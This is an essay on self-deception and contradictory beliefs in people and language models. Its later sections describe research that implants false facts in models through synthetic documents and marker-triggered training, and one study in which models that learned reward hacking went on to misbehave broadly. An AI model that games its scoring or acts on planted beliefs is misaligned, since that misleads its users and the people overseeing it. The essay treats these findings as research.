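In *Doublethink* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody can rationally choose to be biased. His title comes from George Orwell's word for holding two contradictory beliefs at once. Suppose a driver is miserable from worrying about his driving and wonders whether to become overconfident. To decide sensibly, he has to know how much danger overconfidence would put him in, and for that he needs to know how good a driver he is. Once he knows, it is too late to believe otherwise, unless he can forget what he has learned and then forget that he forgot it. If he chooses the bias without finding out, he risks his life without knowing how great the risk is.

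Yudkowsky thinks many people who say they have deceived themselves are mistaken about their own beliefs. In *Belief in Belief* (2007), he discusses Carl Sagan's story of a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. When a visitor asks to see it, the man says it is invisible. When the visitor offers to listen for its breathing, he says it makes no sound, and when the visitor suggests throwing flour in the air to reveal its shape, he says flour passes through it. The man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so he must expect the same results as someone who thinks the garage is empty. Yudkowsky suggests that the man doesn't believe in the dragon but believes that he believes in it, perhaps because he thinks it is good to believe.

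Yudkowsky's *No, Really, I've Deceived Myself* (2009) applies this to a woman he had met. She told him she had been an atheist at school, had decided to act as if she believed in God, and had gradually come to believe. He noticed that she kept saying she believed in God but never said there was a God. When he asked why she was religious, she talked about how her belief helped her, never about how God did. He concluded that she had failed to deceive herself but sincerely thought she had succeeded, and that she might still get some of the benefits, as with a placebo.

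A conversation of a few hours is weak evidence of what someone believes, and people may talk about a belief's benefits because a sceptic asked about them. Yudkowsky's test of whether a person predicts and plans as if the belief were true is still useful. Soares's slogans mostly fail it, but his gut feeling about AI does better because it governed much of what he did each day.

Yudkowsky's argument works best against someone who tries to know the truth and believe the falsehood at the same time. Bénabou and Tirole avoid this conflict by separating the two in time. Maya can judge whether forgetting the bad news would help while she still knows it, and later she no longer knows it. She can still be aware that she forgets bad news, although allowing for this lowers her confidence from 80 per cent to 62.

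The argument against Maya is stronger if her circumstances change. She judged that forgetting would help her write a grant application. If she later has to decide whether to leave her job and live on grants, she will need the information she forgot, and she couldn't have anticipated every use for it while she still knew it.

### Letting beliefs inform one another

Anna Salamon makes a more general case against compartments in *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010). She argues that connecting their beliefs makes people more accurate and better at getting what they want. She thinks many divisions are accidental. People have too many beliefs to revise them all whenever they learn something, so they rely on rough rules about which ones are relevant and often miss some. Someone can be sure that there are no ghosts and still be afraid in a haunted house. Other divisions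 last because they are rewarding. Someone who enjoys feeling important may learn to avoid whatever would make her feel less important.

On her view, Maya should try to change what happens when she thinks about the grant. She could work out which criticisms were fair, ask a colleague to help with the difficult parts, or break the work into easier pieces. She can do these things only if she can draw on what she knows about her weaknesses while planning.

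Egan's example of error-prone belief is the natural reply. Connecting Nadia's beliefs lets her use her medical knowledge to correct what she thinks about the tea, but it also lets her belief about the tea influence her medical decisions. Which happens depends on whether she compares the two beliefs before acting on either. Salamon's advice is therefore better for someone who has time to think than for someone who has just absorbed an advertisement while cooking.

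A defender of Soares can also say that some people have accurate beliefs and still can't get themselves to work. Salamon's suggestions may help them. If they don't help Maya, an accurate belief about the grant does her little good, because she still won't have applied for it.

Deliberately keeping a false belief apart also makes other mistakes harder to find. People find many of their mistakes by noticing that something confuses them and looking into it. A person who protects a few false beliefs has to leave some of this confusion alone. To know which confusion to leave alone, she must examine it, which threatens the protected belief. If she instead avoids anything that feels similar, she will miss mistakes she would have wanted to find.

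### Knowing when to stop

A useful delusion can become dangerous, so an agent needs some way of ending it. The simplest is to keep the true belief and consult it regularly, as Soares recommended. But he can do this only from outside the compartment, and the false belief is most dangerous while he is inside. If he were ill and kept responding to exhaustion by telling himself "My Willpower Does Not Deplete", his accurate beliefs about willpower would help only if something reminded him of them.

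In practice, he says, he didn't force himself to keep working, and real tiredness made him stop despite the slogan, though a passing wish to stop did not. He could act on that feeling without thinking about whether the slogan was true. Like Ellen's dread of her teacher's emails, it is a crude signal, since people can feel fine when they are close to collapse.

Other signals are even simpler. Maya could decide to forget her colleague's comments until the application is in, and ask a friend to bring them up the following week. She would need to remember only that she had made the arrangement. She would then suspect that there was something to bring up, but she could still be confident enough to work, as she is at 62 per cent. If the friend raised the subject only when there was bad news, Maya could infer from the arrangement alone that she had received some, and her confidence would fall to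 40 per cent. To avoid this, she should make the same arrangement every time, including when nobody has criticised her.

A deadline works for Maya because she can tell in advance when her delusion will stop being useful. The overconfident driver can't tell when his will become dangerous, because that depends on whether a bend is too sharp for his actual skill at the speed he is going. A reliable warning system would have to track that skill. If he could consult it, he would know how well he drove. If it worked without his knowledge, it would have to slow the car down for reasons he couldn't see, and he might well override it. He could ask a passenger to tell him when he is going too fast, but that would help only if he believed her.

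## Do people hold contradictory beliefs at the same time?

Maya has forgotten her colleague's criticism, and Allison, on Mele's account, never concluded that her daughter had difficulties, so neither has contradictory beliefs. Lewis and Carlos do, and the access view and the motivated-division view both require that people like them exist. Mele says he knows of no compelling example of a self-deceiver who believes something and its negation at once, and he challenges his readers to find one, though he doesn't claim that holding both beliefs is impossible.

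### What would count as evidence

It is easy to catch people giving inconsistent answers, but much harder to show that they hold inconsistent beliefs. Sommer and Lombrozo set three requirements for showing this. The person must have no chance to learn anything new between answers. Her answers must express beliefs she holds, not guesses. She must also acknowledge the inconsistency, because otherwise she may have understood the questions in a way that makes all her answers correct.

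A lot of familiar evidence doesn't establish that people hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. In some studies, people gave different answers when experimenters repeated a question, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Few people have any belief about this, so they were probably guessing both times. In other studies, the same person explained disease by both microbes and witchcraft. But these explanations are consistent if she thinks that microbes cause the disease and witchcraft determines who catches it, as she might.

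Research on conspiracy theories offers weaker evidence of contradictory beliefs than it first seemed to. Wood, Douglas and Sutton found in *Dead and Alive* (2012) that the more people agreed that Princess Diana was murdered, the more they agreed that she had faked her own death. But van Prooijen and colleagues traced this correlation almost entirely to people who rejected both stories (*Just Dead, Not Alive*, 2023).

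Ratings of two contradictory stories can be correlated even if nobody believes both. Suppose 60 people rate each story 1 on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), and another 40, who are a little more suspicious of official accounts, rate each story 3. The two ratings are perfectly correlated, yet all 100 people think both stories are probably false. Even if a few people did give both stories a 7, some might only be expressing distrust of the authorities.

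### Whales, mammals and hair

Sommer and Lombrozo tried to meet all three requirements with general-knowledge questions. In their first experiment, each participant answered one of four sets of three questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Another asked in which month officials certify the US presidential vote, on what date in 2021 protesters stormed the Capitol, and what official event was taking place there at the time. Someone who answers "December", "6 January" and "the certification of the vote" has contradicted herself.

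Some participants saw the questions in this order, which hides the link between them because the first question comes before any reminder of the relevant facts. Others saw them in reverse, so they had just said whether all mammals have hair and whether whales are mammals when they reached the question about whales and hair. Participants could answer "I don't know" to any question, and Sommer and Lombrozo counted everyone who did so as consistent.

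The analysis covered 500 people, after excluding 49 who had failed attention checks. When the order of the questions hid the link between them, 20.5 per cent gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 per cent when the order revealed it. Only 27 per cent of the first group and 39 per cent of the second gave answers that were both consistent and correct. The others who were consistent had made mistakes that didn't contradict each other or admitted that they didn't know something.

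Participants then saw their three answers together and could change any of them. In the group with the hidden link, 23 per cent did so, compared with 10.7 per cent in the other group. People whose answers were inconsistent were much more likely to make a change. Of the 83 people who changed something, about 70 per cent changed an answer that caused an inconsistency.

Both groups answered the same questions, so the difference between them is good evidence that people are more consistent when the relevant facts are fresh in their minds. It is weaker evidence that they held contradictory beliefs beforehand. Someone who has never thought about whether whales have hair may picture a smooth grey animal and answer no. She doesn't feel that she is guessing, so she doesn't choose "I don't know", but she may have had no opinion until she heard the question. Lewis, by contrast, had been relying on his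 beliefs about Princeton for some time.

The second experiment tested whether participants had merely changed how they understood the questions. Each of 274 people answered one set like the whale questions and one ambiguous set like the duck questions, where "all ducks" can mean all kinds of duck. The questions in both sets came in the order that hid the link. Participants then decided whether to change their answers and explained why. They could say that their original answers were mistaken or that the questions allowed another interpretation.

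| | Questions like those about whales | Questions like those about ducks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of these, those who blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, those who blamed their interpretation | 56% | 87% |

People blamed their answers for a contradiction five times as often with the whales as with the ducks. The two rates should have been about the same if people had contradicted themselves about whales only because they misunderstood a question. Still, more than half of those who were inconsistent on the whale-type questions blamed their interpretation. Some of them may have been right, since "all mammals have hair" can be a loose way of describing typical mammals. Others may have preferred to claim a misunderstanding rather than admit a mistake.

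For a strict estimate, Sommer and Lombrozo counted only the participants who gave inconsistent answers, chose to change them, and attributed the inconsistency to the answers themselves. These made up 8 per cent of the sample, or about 22 people. They call this estimate highly conservative. It guards against counting misunderstandings as contradictory beliefs, but less well against counting guesses, because people can also say that an answer was wrong when they had only just made it up.

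The estimate also leaves out anyone who has contradictory beliefs but won't admit it. That makes little difference for beliefs about whales, but it would exclude most of the self-deceivers Davidson describes. If Carlos took part in a similar experiment about his driving test, he might look at his answers and insist they were consistent.

These participants also didn't have to find the conflict on their own. Sommer and Lombrozo showed them their three answers on one screen, much as a friend could have reminded Lewis where he had pointed from the train. Some people in the hidden-link group may already have noticed the conflict when they reached the question about all mammals, but the published results don't show how many did.

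### Is inconsistency the normal condition?

Sommer and Lombrozo think their results support a more general proposal from *A Hobgoblin of Large Minds* (Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer, 2023), which is that inconsistency is the default. Nobody has time to compare every belief with all the others, so we should expect people to have many beliefs that conflict. Philosophers and psychologists usually assume instead that a person's beliefs will be consistent unless something interferes, and then look for the interference. On the 2023 proposal, researchers need to explain why people are as consistent as they are, and the suggested explanation is that people correct conflicts only among beliefs that come to mind together.

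If this is right, people can hold contradictory beliefs without having a motive or keeping the beliefs in separate compartments. The experiments show only that some contradictions arise without a motive. They are convincing on that point, since hardly anyone has a reason to protect the belief that whales are hairless. Sommer and Lombrozo accept that motives may matter in other cases.

Their argument against compartments is a dilemma. If people sort beliefs into compartments by topic, then all three beliefs about whales and mammals probably belong in the same one, where they should have corrected each other. If every belief has its own compartment, then talking about compartments adds nothing to talking about beliefs.

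A defender of compartments can reply that they need not follow topics. In Elga and Rayo's access table, answering a question about whales out of the blue and answering it right after a question about mammals can have separate rows, with different information available in each. This fits the experiment's result. The reply helps Bendaña and Mandelbaum less, because they treat their separate stores as real parts of memory and so need evidence of where one ends and the next begins.

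Such evidence might come from finding that beliefs change in groups. For example, experimenters could look for people who say that whales have no hair and don't produce milk, and see whether a single reminder that whales are mammals leads them to correct both answers. If it did, these people might have one compartment in which whales are like fish and another in which they are mammals. But someone with no compartments could also infer both corrections from the reminder. For the result to be evidence of compartments, the reminder would have to bring back other facts about whales that the person couldn't have inferred from it.

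Sommer and Lombrozo also consider the objection that they found conflicts only among standing beliefs. Lewis's conflict was among standing beliefs too, so this is no reason to dismiss their results. A more important limitation is that a participant can hold all three beliefs about whales and mammals without believing both that whales have hair and that they don't. Davidson's balding man believes something and its direct negation, and the first psychologists to test for self-deception were looking for people like him.

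### Failing to recognise one's own voice

Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim gave a demanding definition of self-deception in *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon* (1979). It requires a self-deceiver to hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it.

To find people who met all four conditions, Gur and Sackeim asked 60 undergraduates to identify recorded voices, some of which were their own. They also measured the participants' skin conductance, which rises with arousal and tends to respond when a person recognises a voice. Some participants said that a recording of their own voice was someone else's, yet their skin responded as if they had recognised it. Gur and Sackeim took the spoken answer as evidence of one belief and the skin response as evidence of the opposite one. Further measures indicated that participants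 didn't know they had made mistakes.

To test for a motive, they had another 60 undergraduates experience either success or failure before playing them the recordings. Those who had failed were more likely to misidentify their own voices, and those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's. This fits the idea that people who have just done badly would rather not be confronted with themselves. It is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters created the difference in mood.

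But a skin response may not indicate a belief. A walker can flinch at a curved stick without believing, even unconsciously, that it is a snake. Mele suggests that a person's body may react to her own voice in the same way, before she has recognised it at any level. He adds that Sackeim later conceded this point.

Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, raised a second problem. They got nearly identical results with voices that were not the listener's own, which according to Mele belonged to acquaintances. So the skin may respond to any familiar voice. A listener could then believe that a voice isn't hers while her skin responds to its familiarity, without holding contradictory beliefs. Gibbins and Douglas also offered other explanations of the evidence about motives, and concluded that Sackeim and Gur had yet to prove their theory.

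In a commentary printed with Mele's article, Sackeim and Gur asked how anyone could stop processing threatening information without recognising that it was threatening. This is close to Sartre's objection to the censor, and a crude cue like Ellen's flash of dread is again a possible answer. Their stronger point was that nobody can tell how common self-deception with contradictory beliefs is without a reliable way to measure it outside the laboratory. Mele thinks such cases are exceptional, but the weakness of the voice experiments doesn't show that they are. Krebs, Ward and Racine similarly argue in another commentary that even if a person could have deceived herself without contradictory beliefs, it doesn't follow that she did.

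Another skin-conductance experiment has the same problem. According to PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception*, people who were unsure how well they had performed showed more arousal than people telling the truth and less than people who were lying. The article interprets this as a trace of unconscious deception. But being unsure whether one's claim is true could be mildly stressful in itself. Mele's self-deceivers, who suspect the truth without believing it, would probably show similar arousal.

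### Cold water and a healthy heart

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tried to observe self-deception in people's behavior. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), they recruited 38 undergraduates for a supposed study of the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Each student held a forearm in circulating cold water until it became intolerable, then exercised, and later put the arm back in the water.

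Before the second attempt, the experimenters told some students that people with healthy hearts and long lives could tolerate the cold for longer after exercise. They told the others that such people could tolerate it for less time. Students' tolerance times tended to change in the direction they had heard was healthy. Because the two groups changed in opposite directions, getting used to the water can't explain the result.

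Keeping an arm in cold water doesn't strengthen the heart, so the students were producing a sign of good health without improving their health. To find the sign reassuring, they had to believe they weren't producing it on purpose. Most of them denied having tried to change their tolerance. Exploring Your Mind, a popular psychology website, reports that 29 denied it and that 60 per cent of them concluded that their hearts were healthy. These figures may be unreliable, because the same article gets the number of participants wrong.

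Quattrone and Tversky argued that many of the students believed they hadn't tried to change their tolerance, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that the students had a motive and that most of their denials were sincere, but he sees no need for the second belief. We can explain why a student kept her arm in the water by supposing only that she wanted a healthy heart and thought that lasting longer would be a sign of one. She didn't also have to believe that this was why she was doing it.

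He compares her to Ann, who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love and thinks they would love a successful lawyer. Ann believes she is going only because she wants to practise law. She is wrong about her motive, but she need not also have a hidden, correct belief about it. This seems the better interpretation of the cold-water results, because people often don't know why they do things, and the experiment didn't separately test whether the students knew their motives at some level.

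Quattrone and Tversky suggested how the students could have missed what they were doing. Most people think pain thresholds are outside their control, so a student who lasted longer could easily conclude that she hadn't done it on purpose. Mele can use this explanation too. The student's wish could have led her to focus on the thought that pain is involuntary instead of on how much her arm was hurting.

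In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Only one theory let participants imagine that, by voting, they could induce people like them to vote too. A participant's own vote had the same effect on the result under both theories, but more participants said they would vote if they had read the theory that made voting a good sign. The two experiments therefore support the claim that people choose actions for what those actions seem to indicate. The voting experiment gives even less reason to posit hidden beliefs, because people can openly treat their own decision as evidence of what similar people will do.

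*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) extended the idea in four experiments. Participants heard that speed indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence, then had to track dots on a screen as fast as they could. They deceived themselves only when feedback on their performance used vague terms instead of precise values. This fits Mele's account well, because vague feedback leaves room for a favourable interpretation. But it doesn't rule out motivated division, since precise feedback might also force someone to face a belief she had been avoiding. It also doesn't replicate the cold-water experiment, which used a different task and only 38 people.

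The commentators Howard Rachlin and Marvin Frankel proposed a variation on that experiment. They thought hypochondriacs value the benefits of being ill, so they predicted that hypochondriacs would change their tolerance in the unhealthy direction. That result would be good evidence that the participants' motives mattered, but it wouldn't show whether they believed, at any level, that they were changing their tolerance on purpose.

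### Hypnosis and divided identities

Hypnotised people sometimes make two conflicting claims aloud. Irving Kirsch described one such case in a commentary on Mele's article. After a hypnotist suggested that their arms were rigid, 134 students appeared unable to bend them. Once the hypnosis was over, 62 of them (46 per cent) said both that they had tried to bend the arm and that they could have if they had really wanted to. In a test of suggested amnesia, 31 of 70 people said both that they had written down everything they could remember and that they could have remembered the missing items if they had really wanted to.

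Kirsch concludes that these students were aware of both beliefs but not of the conflict between them. If so, they differ from Gur and Sackeim's self-deceivers, who are supposed to be unaware of one of the beliefs. But the two statements may not conflict. A student who made a half-hearted effort could truthfully say that she had tried and that she would have succeeded if she had wanted it more. Kirsch's experiment would have been stronger if he had shown the students both statements and asked whether they saw a conflict, as Sommer and Lombrozo did.

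People diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder seem to show a much deeper division. Someone with the disorder may say, in one identity, that she remembers nothing she learned in another. Krebs, Ward and Racine cite such patients as people who appear to believe and disbelieve something at the same time. But the psychologist Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues found that indirect tests could still reveal memories that patients reported not sharing across identities. Such a test might measure whether a patient responds to a familiar word or fact at a different speed from an unfamiliar one, without asking her what she remembers.

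These results mean that a patient's sincere report that she doesn't remember something is poor evidence that the information is unavailable. An access table based only on her reports would leave out information that still affects what she does. But the indirect tests don't show that she has contradictory beliefs, for the same reason the skin responses didn't. Being quicker or slower to respond to a fact isn't the same as believing it. Mele also doubts that such patients, if they really have separate identities, are deceiving *themselves*, since one identity hiding things from another would be more like one person deceiving another.

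### An experiment to separate motive from access

Sommer and Lombrozo varied how easily people could bring their beliefs together, but on topics where people had no motive to keep them apart. Quattrone and Tversky gave people a motive, but had no good way to detect a second belief. An experiment that varied the ease and also supplied a motive could help to distinguish the views. The motive would have to be mild. Christian Perring, another of Mele's commentators, points out that people probably deceive themselves most about very upsetting news, which researchers can't ethically give to volunteers.

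Suppose participants attempt 20 puzzles, and one of them, Rosa, learns that she solved 8. Later, the experimenters tell everyone that all quick learners solve at least 12, a rule they made up and will explain afterwards. They then tell half the participants that they can earn money by convincing an interviewer that they are quick learners. Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiments suggest that this offer would be enough to make people overconfident.

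Before the interview, each participant privately says whether she is a quick learner. After some unrelated questions, she states her score and the rule and says whether she accepts it. If Rosa says that she is a quick learner, that she solved 8 puzzles, and that all quick learners solve at least 12, her answers cannot all be true. The experimenters then cancel the interviews and ask the same questions again, without showing participants their earlier answers. Other participants, who never expected an interview, answer the questions at the same times.

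| | Before the interview | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor access alone | Both groups contradict themselves equally often | The cancellation makes no difference |
| Motivated division | People expecting an interview contradict themselves more often | The extra contradictions mostly disappear, without a reminder |
| Biased treatment of evidence, without contradictory beliefs | People expecting an interview rate themselves more highly, but also misremember their scores or reject the rule | Their mistakes about the score mostly remain |

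The cancellation removes Rosa's motive without giving her any new information about her ability. If she had remembered her score all along but kept it apart from her opinion of herself, she should now find it easier to connect the two. If her wish to do well had made her misremember the score as 13, losing the motive wouldn't restore the correct number. Participants might differ in which of these they do, so the experimenters would need to look at each person's answers as well as the group averages.

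The experimenters could then show participants their answers side by side, but they would have to leave some of the interviews in place. If seeing the answers together removed the contradictions among people with no interview to prepare for, but not the extra ones among people who still expected an interview, the motive would have some effect beyond keeping beliefs from coming to mind.

They would also have to pay for accurate private answers at every stage, with more at stake than in the interview. Otherwise, someone who knew she was a slow learner and was only practising her pitch would give the same answers as someone with divided beliefs.

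## Do language models store contradictory beliefs for different contexts?

Researchers can choose which texts to train a language model on, change one thing and train it again, and measure what happens inside the model as it answers. This brings them much closer to seeing whether two beliefs are stored in separate places than psychologists can get with people, because psychologists can't choose everything a person reads or look inside a person's memory.

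A language model learns facts by learning to predict text. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. The model might learn that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club because this makes some sentences easier to predict. The same fact may appear in an English encyclopedia, a Spanish fan page and a pub quiz. The model could learn it once and use it in all three contexts, or learn it separately for each.

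### One text in several vocabularies

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested which of these happens when nothing on the surface of the texts connects them. A model reads each token as a number, and their basic vocabulary had 16,384 tokens. To make a second version of a text, they added 16,384 to every number, so if "apple" was token 500 in the first version, it was token 16,884 in the second. They created up to eight versions and divided the training data evenly among them. The versions had the same grammar and contained the same kinds of facts, like a language and a cipher of it, but had no tokens in common.

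Learning became slower with each version of English added, although a model that spotted the pattern could have learned English once and applied it to every version. To predict text equally well, one model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps with eight versions as with one. Models trained on more versions also ended up worse, even after far more training than such small models usually get. This held at all six sizes tested, from about a million parameters to about a billion.

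The lasting gap suggests that the versions were competing for the model's capacity. When Howe and Wingate replaced the second version with random noise, the model predicted English as well as if there had been no second version, but it predicted English less well when the second version was Russian. So the model seems to use its capacity for any structure it can learn, including structure it has already learned elsewhere.

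Howe and Wingate showed that these models could share what they learned across versions. When they gave "apple" and every other token the same starting values in all versions, then let the values drift apart during training, the model learned as efficiently as one with a single version. They also took a model trained on one version and copied what it had learned about each token into new versions, and it soon recovered its original performance. A shared solution therefore exists, but ordinary training from a random start doesn't find it.

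Howe and Wingate tried to fix this by showing models which texts correspond, adding passages that appeared first in one version and then in another. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most conditions they predicted ordinary text no better than before. At about a billion parameters, translation helped a model with eight versions, but only once translations made up half of its training data. With two versions, more translation made the model slightly worse. Training a small model directly to represent a passage similarly in different versions closed more than 80 per cent of the gap with eight versions, but none of it with two. Howe and Wingate don't know why sharing becomes easier with more versions.

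The translation result matters most for finding contradictions. These models could turn any passage from one version into another, but they kept learning the versions separately. Being able to translate between two compartments did not lead them to use each to correct the other.

Training a model on the same facts in two formats can even make it worse at recalling them. Howe and Wingate trained small models on facts about 15,000 invented people. A model trained only on biographies could complete 83.8 per cent of the facts in them. When the training data also presented the facts as questions and answers, this fell to 18.8 per cent. Giving the two formats separate vocabularies, so that the model couldn't mix them, raised it to 51.5 per cent.

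The models are small, and Howe and Wingate accept that the effect may disappear in larger ones. The separate vocabularies are also a worst case, because real languages share names, numerals and many words. In their closest test of real languages, small models trained on English and Chinese Wikipedia did only slightly better with a shared vocabulary than with separate ones, but that was early in training.

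A model could also store beliefs separately without contradicting itself. All eight versions came from the same body of text, so a model that learned them separately would be unlikely to hold contradictory beliefs. It would be in Lewis's position only if it had learned conflicting things from different versions.

### Facts a model can reach only in some contexts

Much larger models also have trouble using what they have learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the fact appeared and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. A fact counted as *encoded* if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of these tasks. It counted as *known* only if the model could also answer four questions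 without the article, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the most capable models tested, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly, and 11 to 12 per cent even when they could generate intermediate reasoning before answering. Egan's Lucille had the same kind of problem when she couldn't name the youngest von Trapp child but recognised "Gretl" at once.

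Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A model was counted as having encoded a fact if it passed at least one of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passed four out of four. A model with an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each test would appear to encode 96 per cent of the facts and know only 41 per cent, even if every context were equally hard. But the failures weren't spread evenly. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from rarely visited pages, almost as many as from popular ones (99.5 per cent). Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones.

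The direction of the question mattered too. Lukas Berglund and colleagues had earlier described the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't supply A when asked about B. The name is slightly misleading because the curse applies only to reversals that follow from the original statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that some reversals don't follow. For example, a whale is a mammal, but a mammal need not be a whale.

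In frontier models, the reversal curse now looks more like a moderate difficulty with recall than evidence that models store a fact in one direction only, as many researchers had inferred. When Calderon and colleagues looked only at encoded facts, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse, and thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones.

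A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still not store it as one fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined training methods that overcome the reversal curse and found little evidence that they produce a single representation of each fact. The models' internal representations were consistent with separate entries for the two directions. Such a model could pass every consistency test until someone corrected only one of the entries.

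Models designed for thinking used it to recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The questions needed no chain of inference, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. This is encouraging for a model's ability to detect its own contradictions, because reasoning for longer may let it reach information it would otherwise use only in another context.

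Most of these recall failures were wrong answers, since the models rarely declined to answer. A model might complete the article with "the Boardwalk" and then name a different club when asked. The two answers conflict, but the second may be a guess, like many of people's answers about airports or whales. The wrong answer would look more like a belief if the model gave it every time.

### Conflicting answers

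Models sometimes change their answers systematically with the language of the question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how eight models would vote on Swiss ballot proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 per cent of the votes and Claude on 93.8 per cent, but Llama did so on only 58.3 per cent and Mistral on 50 per cent. Mistral supported 17 per cent of the proposals in German and 82 per cent in Romansh. However, it refused to answer 42 per cent of the time in Romansh, and counting those refusals as votes against would reduce its support there to about 48 per cent.

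Only Llama and Mistral showed statistically significant differences between languages. The other models' occasional disagreements may have been noise. Since these are political opinions, a model without a settled view could lean differently in German and Romansh without having learned any conflicting facts.

A model can give contradictory answers because its sources conflict, rather than because it has stored contradictory beliefs. Ki, Zhang and Cucerzan (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, tested models with Wikipedia articles in different languages that gave conflicting accounts of the same fact. The answers strongly favoured the article in the language of the question. The contradiction was in the documents, and the models need not have stored either account.

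*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) looked for contradictions among models' answers to related questions. The researchers wrote 390 case files on topics such as scheduling and access control, each with several questions about what followed from the file. Five openly available models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, answered 74 to 80 per cent of the questions correctly without step-by-step reasoning. But a model's answers about a file could all be true together, given the facts in the file, only 46 to 56 per cent of the time. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 50 to 60 per cent. Adding a logic program that checked the answers and prompted the model to repair conflicts raised it to 88 to 94 per cent.

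These figures overstate how often the models contradicted themselves. If a case file rules something out and a model says that it follows, that one answer makes the whole set of answers inconsistent with the file. The models were also given the premises every time, so the failures reflect poor reasoning more than separately stored beliefs. The labels are somewhat uncertain too, because the paper states in one place that software verified all of them and in another that it checked 50 of the 390 cases.

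### Teaching a model something false

Researchers can create a conflict in a model's memory by training it on false information that contradicts facts from its earlier training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* using *synthetic document finetuning*. They used another model to generate tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if a false claim were true, then trained Llama 3.3 on these along with ordinary web pages.

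The method often worked well. After training on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model used the new temperature when writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. When Slocum and colleagues told the trained models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, the beliefs weakened only slightly. Extra reasoning also made little difference. In one example, a second model trained on the same claim mentioned that 350°F was common advice, compared the two temperatures and chose 450°F.

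The method was less reliable when the claim contradicted basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked what was false in a passage that stated the law, it correctly identified the law. This is one of the best candidates for a cross-context contradiction in a language model, because the model seems to rely on the new belief when solving problems and the old one when looking for errors.

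But a single, shaky belief could explain both responses. Suppose the model is 60 per cent confident in the inverse cube law and 95 per cent confident in each of four other claims in the passage. It will use the law in physics problems because it thinks the law is probably true. If it then learns that exactly one of the five claims is false, and treats them as independent, the probability that the law is the false one is

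(0.4 × 0.95⁴) / (0.4 × 0.95⁴ + 4 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95³) ≈ 76 per cent.

Asking the model to find an error could by itself change its answer. A better test would also give it a passage stating the correct inverse square law. A model with a single uncertain belief should object to that law too, since it assigns the law a probability of at most 40 per cent. A model that returns to its old beliefs about physics whenever it acts as a critic should not object to it.

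Slocum and colleagues also examined their models with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Standard probes classified most implanted claims as true, except for the most absurd. Stricter probes could distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, though not the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the models disbelieved the falsehoods, because the documents used to implant them contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have detected that difference.

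Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, built a model whose beliefs depend on markers in its instructions. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, placing each claim between "facts" markers before its document. When they then put new false claims between the markers, the model treated them as its own knowledge in 86 per cent of its responses to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent before training. Words such as "false" and "wrong" hardly appeared in a readout of its internal activity as it answered.

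This is close to a deliberately created compartment, because what the model treats as true depends on the text between the markers. But the claim comes from the prompt, so the model hasn't stored it alongside the truth. When a user challenged the belief, the model also dropped it more easily than beliefs implanted by ordinary finetuning.

A change in what a model says can leave an older association in place. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then described it favourably, but when they later learned to reward hack, they still began to misbehave in many other ways. Earlier research had found that models often misbehave more broadly after learning to reward hack, and that telling them during that training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this.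 The documents had changed the models' opinions about reward hacking without removing its association with bad behaviour. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explained the return of implicit biases in a similar way.

### Do a model's choices match its probabilities?

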